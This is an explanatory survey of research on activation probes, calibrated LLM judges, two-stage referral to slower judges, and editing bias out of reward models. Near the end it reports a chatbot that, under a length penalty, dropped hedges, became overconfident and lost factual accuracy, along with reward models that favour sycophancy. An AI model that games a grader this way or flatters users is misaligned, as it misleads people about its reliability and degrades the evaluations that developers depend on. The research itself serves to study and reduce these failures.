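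Probes can estimate a model's chance of success before it finishes answering. In *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, David (2025) tested two eight-billion-parameter models on 1,500 mathematics problems, half easy and half hard. After four tokens of reasoning, a probe predicted with an AUC of 0.84 whether the final answer would be right. A predictor that combined the length of the text so far with the model's uncertainty about its next word reached at most 0.59.

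Much of the probe's success may come from recognising how difficult a problem is. One of the models, Qwen3-8B, solved 85.1% of the easy problems and 32.1% of the hard ones. At those rates, a probe that detected only which group a problem came from would have an AUC of about 0.77. Within each group, the probe's AUC after four tokens was 0.77 for easy problems and 0.72 for hard ones, so it detected more than the grouping, though this could still be finer differences in difficulty. The models also had a limit of 512 tokens, so some answers counted as wrong may have been unfinished.

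Probes of a model's activations don't always predict success better than methods that use only the visible text. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), probes applied before the model wrote anything usually did better than a classifier that saw only the words of the question. But for one model on problems from the AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, the word classifier did better, with an AUC of 0.84 against the probe's 0.77. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) found that some methods that used the visible text did about as well as the probe across different questions, although the activations still helped distinguish two answers to the same question.

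These experiments concern models answering questions. For models acting as judges, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Judges*, trained probes on the judges' activations after they had reasoned, to estimate whether the verdict was right. They wanted calibrated estimates, so that verdicts with 80% confidence would be right 80% of the time. A calibrated confidence of *q* gives odds of q/(1 − q) that the verdict is right, which tells a user how much weight to give it.

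For a judge built on Llama 70B, the probe's confidence differed from the judge's accuracy by an average of 2.5 percentage points on questions with a correct answer. The gap was 13 points when the judge stated its own confidence, and about 20 when the researchers asked it ten times and measured how often its verdicts agreed. The probe also needed about a tenth of the computing power of repeated asking. On the easier pairs in RewardBench, however, the probes were too cautious, and the judges' stated confidence was often closer to their actual accuracy. A developer relying on the probe there would send more verdicts for review than necessary.

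### Referring doubtful cases to a slower judge

A two-stage system accepts the fast verdict when confidence is high and otherwise uses a slower judge. Xu, Lu and colleagues sent the pairs least familiar to their reward model to DeepSeek-R1. The table shows percentage accuracy on RM-Bench.

| System | Elaborate answer better | Similar style | Plain answer better | Overall | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
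| Reward model alone | 87.2 | 72.0 | 44.9 | 68.0 | 518 |
| Random 44% referred | 91.0 | 81.3 | 59.1 | 77.1 | 2,615 |
| Most uncertain 44% referred | 93.6 | 86.9 | 65.3 | 81.9 | 3,007 |
| DeepSeek-R1 alone | 94.0 | 91.3 | 78.9 | 88.1 | 5,642 |

Referring pairs to DeepSeek-R1 based on uncertainty worked better than referring them at random, and the system took a little over half as long as DeepSeek-R1 alone. Referral closed 94% of the gap to DeepSeek-R1 where style favored the right answer, but only 60% where it favored the wrong one. When style led the reward model to a wrong verdict, the model's uncertainty was often too low.

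Li and colleagues tested a system with a faster first stage, Jev, and a stronger second stage, GPT-6. Jev cost $0.044 per 1,000 verdicts and typically took 0.15 seconds per verdict, compared with $12.18 and 1.89 seconds for GPT-6. The system showed Jev each pair in both orders, averaged its probabilities, and referred the pair to GPT-6 if the average was below 90%. They had chosen this threshold using 96 other pairs.

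The system referred 31.5% of 1,610 new pairs to GPT-6, including 85% of those Jev got wrong. It scored 93.4% at 41% of the cost of using GPT-6 alone, which scored 92.5%. It could beat GPT-6 because Jev was right on some pairs that GPT-6 got wrong. Most of the pairs were fairly easy, though. On the JudgeBench pairs among them, the system referred 65%, saved only a third of the cost and scored slightly lower than GPT-6. In a later live test on 570 pairs from two new sources, it referred 74%, matched GPT-6's accuracy exactly and saved a quarter of the cost.

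The threshold has to suit the task. When Li and colleagues used GPT-5.6 as the second judge, the same selection method produced a threshold of 70%, which lowered accuracy on JudgeBench by 4.8 points. Only 32 of the 96 pairs used to choose that threshold came from JudgeBench. They recommend labelling about 100 pairs from the intended task and accepting a threshold only if a pessimistic estimate of the accuracy loss is at most two points. In their simulations, this reduced the risk of losing more than two points from about 45% to about 5%.

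The right threshold also depends on the cost of a mistake. If the second judge were always right and cost 1.2 cents per case, accepting a fast verdict would make sense whenever

(1 − q) × cost of a wrong verdict < 1.2 cents.

If an error costs 10 cents, as it might when filtering training data, 88% confidence is enough to rely on the verdict. If an error costs $10, the confidence needed is about 99.9%.

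Confidence is least useful when a shortcut causes the error. When Jev was at least 90% confident, it was wrong on 1.5% of pairs where the better answer was more elaborate and 7.9% of pairs where the worse answer was more elaborate. The length example suggests why, since it shows that a cue that was more reliable in training can cause more confident errors later. In that example, the reward model was only 61% confident when length and content disagreed, so a confidence threshold would catch most of its errors. If longer answers had been better in 99% of the training pairs, its confidence in the same conflict would have been about 95%.

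Other results show that referral has limits. On 200 general chatbot responses with no reference text, Jev and two GPT models were near chance at detecting false statements, though their confidence averaged above 90%. Jev's confidence had an AUC of 0.498 for detecting its own errors there, so no threshold could have helped. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) examined using a judge to pick the best of several answers. Referring cases where the top scores were close captured only 5% of the possible gain, while asking the judge for a confidence interval captured 26%. In the rubric experiments of Rao and Callison-Burch, referral mainly saved money. Two-stage systems beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 points, even when the researchers used the correct answers to choose the thresholds.

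The first stage can also be a probe on a model that is already running, which adds almost no computation. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) combined probes with language-model monitors to look for conversations with high stakes for the user. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) cites work by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues in which a system of this kind kept most of a language model's performance in detecting misuse while using not much more computation than the probe.

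### Editing the grader

A developer who controls a grader can try to remove the bias instead of discounting the verdicts. Fein and colleagues reduced length bias by removing one direction from reward models' final activations, and they used the same method on a bias against expressions of uncertainty. When a right answer began with "I'm not entirely sure", the models' accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. Removing the corresponding direction made this drop smaller and barely changed average accuracy on a general benchmark.

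This technique worked poorly on sycophancy because agreement with the user is partly a useful signal. When a user suggested a wrong answer, the five models favoured it on 24 to 63% of the questions they otherwise got right. Removing the direction for agreement also made the models less likely to favour a user's suggestion when it was correct.

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, edit only the weights **w** in the reward model's final component. For each of several features, such as length, formatting and confidence, they find the direction **c** in which activations vary with the feature. They then replace the weights with

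**w**′ = **w** − λ (**w** · **c** / **c** · **c**) **c**.

Setting λ = 1 removes the score's dependence on activations along **c**, and smaller values remove part of it. For each new dataset, the method applies the edits for the features that seem to affect the scores most. This doesn't require knowing which answers are better.

The editing raised the average accuracy of five reward models from 52.5% to 60.8% on the RM-Bench pairs where style misleads, and from 67.0% to 73.9% on a general test of bias. On a set of human preferences that conflict with style, it raised accuracy from 32.8% to 50.8%. That gain is large, but 50.8% is close to chance. Style no longer systematically misled the models on these pairs, but they still couldn't tell which answer was better, so their verdicts there still deserve almost no weight.

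A different approach makes the grader's preferences visible from the start. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) fits a reward model whose score is a weighted combination of named behaviours. The training preferences came from a Gemma model guided by Claude's constitution. Sycophancy received a positive weight, although the constitution discourages it. A developer can see this preference and require the weight to be zero or negative, whereas in an ordinary reward model it would be hidden among billions of weights. It is also harder for the model to learn a bias based on something outside the named behaviours, such as a person's gender.

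### When one bias replaces another

After a bias is removed from a reward model, a chatbot still has an incentive to find other ways of scoring well. *Reward Bias Substitution* demonstrates this with a small Llama model trained against a leading reward model, with a penalty subtracted for each token. At the strongest setting, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, but the chatbot's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Its confidence also predicted its correctness less well, with the AUC falling from 0.72 to 0.65. Training without the penalty caused none of these changes.

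A likely explanation is that when a chatbot is under pressure to be brief, leaving out hedges both shortens its answer and raises the score it gets from reward models.

The evidence that penalising length increases sycophancy is weaker. The same researchers analysed 14,375 responses from eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, so a length penalty could in principle favour sycophancy. But sycophancy did not change significantly in the training experiment.

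A fixed set of test answers can't reveal this kind of substitution. *Reward Bias Substitution* proves that the same reward model, edit and test results are compatible with a successful repair, a shift to another bias, or an overcorrection that lowers quality. The outcome depends on the chatbot that developers train, because training moves its answers away from those in the test. None of the 30 published repair methods surveyed in the paper came with enough evidence to show that it worked.

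They recommend using the edited reward model to train at least two different chatbots, or to select among their answers, and measuring length, confidence, sycophancy and correctness in the results. Liu and colleagues did part of this by training two chatbots with an edited reward model. Both were less wordy and less sycophantic than chatbots trained with the original, with similar or better quality. But Claude Sonnet 5 judged wordiness, sycophancy and quality, so its biases could have affected the results. The main comparison also did not measure expressed confidence or factual accuracy, the two things that got worse under the length penalty.
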